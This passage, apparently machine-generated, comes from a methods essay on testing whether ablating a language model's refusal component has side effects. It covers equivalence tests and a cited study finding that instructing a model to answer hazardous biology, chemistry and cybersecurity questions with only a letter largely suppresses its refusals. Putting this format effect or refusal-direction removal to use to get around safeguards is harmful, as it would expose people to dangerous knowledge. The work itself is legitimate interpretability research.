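Failing to find a significant effect isn't evidence that there is none. To show that any effect is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the margin. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. Ong and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Schuirmann on using such tests in drug research to show that two products deliver nearly the same amount of a drug.

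Suppose each of A's effects has a standard error of 1 point.

| Behaviour | Points lost | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Any effect is too small to count |
| Arithmetic | 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Any effect is too small to count |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Undecided |

A has no off-target effects by the simple count, but the data don't yet show that it spares truthfulness. B lost 5 points on harm recognition, though the true loss might be less than 4. With two separate groups of 100 prompts and success rates near 50%, the interval would extend almost 12 points on either side of the estimate, so no result could pass the test.

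The experimenter should also report the smallest effect the study could have detected. In Ong and colleagues' study, this was 0.10 to 0.12 on the four-point scale. Without this figure, readers can't tell whether an empty cell means the ablation had no important effect or the experiment was too small to find one.

### How the answer format changes refusal

The format of a question can affect refusal as much as an ablation does. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama and a Qwen model questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused when they were open-ended. It answered those questions correctly about as often as questions it never refused, so its refusals had little to do with whether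 it knew the answer.

Much of the change came from the instruction to reply with only a letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice, this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal's typical first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice had much less effect.

Epifantsev and colleagues then removed ten attention heads that promote the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but these heads account for only a small part of the competition, and refusal didn't return in Qwen.

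An experimenter who measured refusal only with multiple-choice questions could remove the refusal direction and find no change, because the model would almost never refuse in that format even before the removal. Multiple-choice tests can also miss side effects, as MMLU did in one of Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma models. The panel should therefore test each important behaviour in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

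Using multiple-choice questions to hold refusal fixed in a mediation test also weakens the internal refusal signal. In Llama, activations on the multiple-choice versions were only about a third as similar to the refusal direction as activations on the open-ended ones. If that signal also affects truthfulness, the format would hide a horizontal effect.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses often predict the same result from removing a single component, so the experimenter needs the other tests to tell them apart. More than one hypothesis can be true of the same model. For example, part of a side effect may be spurious and the rest horizontal.

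| Hypothesis | Removing one component | Result that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is localized and its component is specific | Most refusals stop, and little else changes | Equivalence tests succeed across the panel, and removing likely backups as well reveals no hidden side effects |
| Refusal is localized and its component is horizontally pleiotropic | Most refusals stop, and other behaviours change | The other changes remain when refusal is held fixed, and control edits don't cause them |
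| Refusal is localized and its component is vertically pleiotropic | Most refusals stop, and other behaviours change | The other changes disappear when refusal is held fixed, and other ways of suppressing refusal also cause them |
| The side effects are spurious | Most refusals stop, and other behaviours change | Control edits cause the same changes, or a more precise edit avoids them |
| Refusal has a backup | Refusal hardly changes | Removing both components costs far more than the sum of their separate effects |
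| Refusal is distributed | Refusal falls slightly | Many components have similar small effects, which build up gradually as the experimenter removes more of them |
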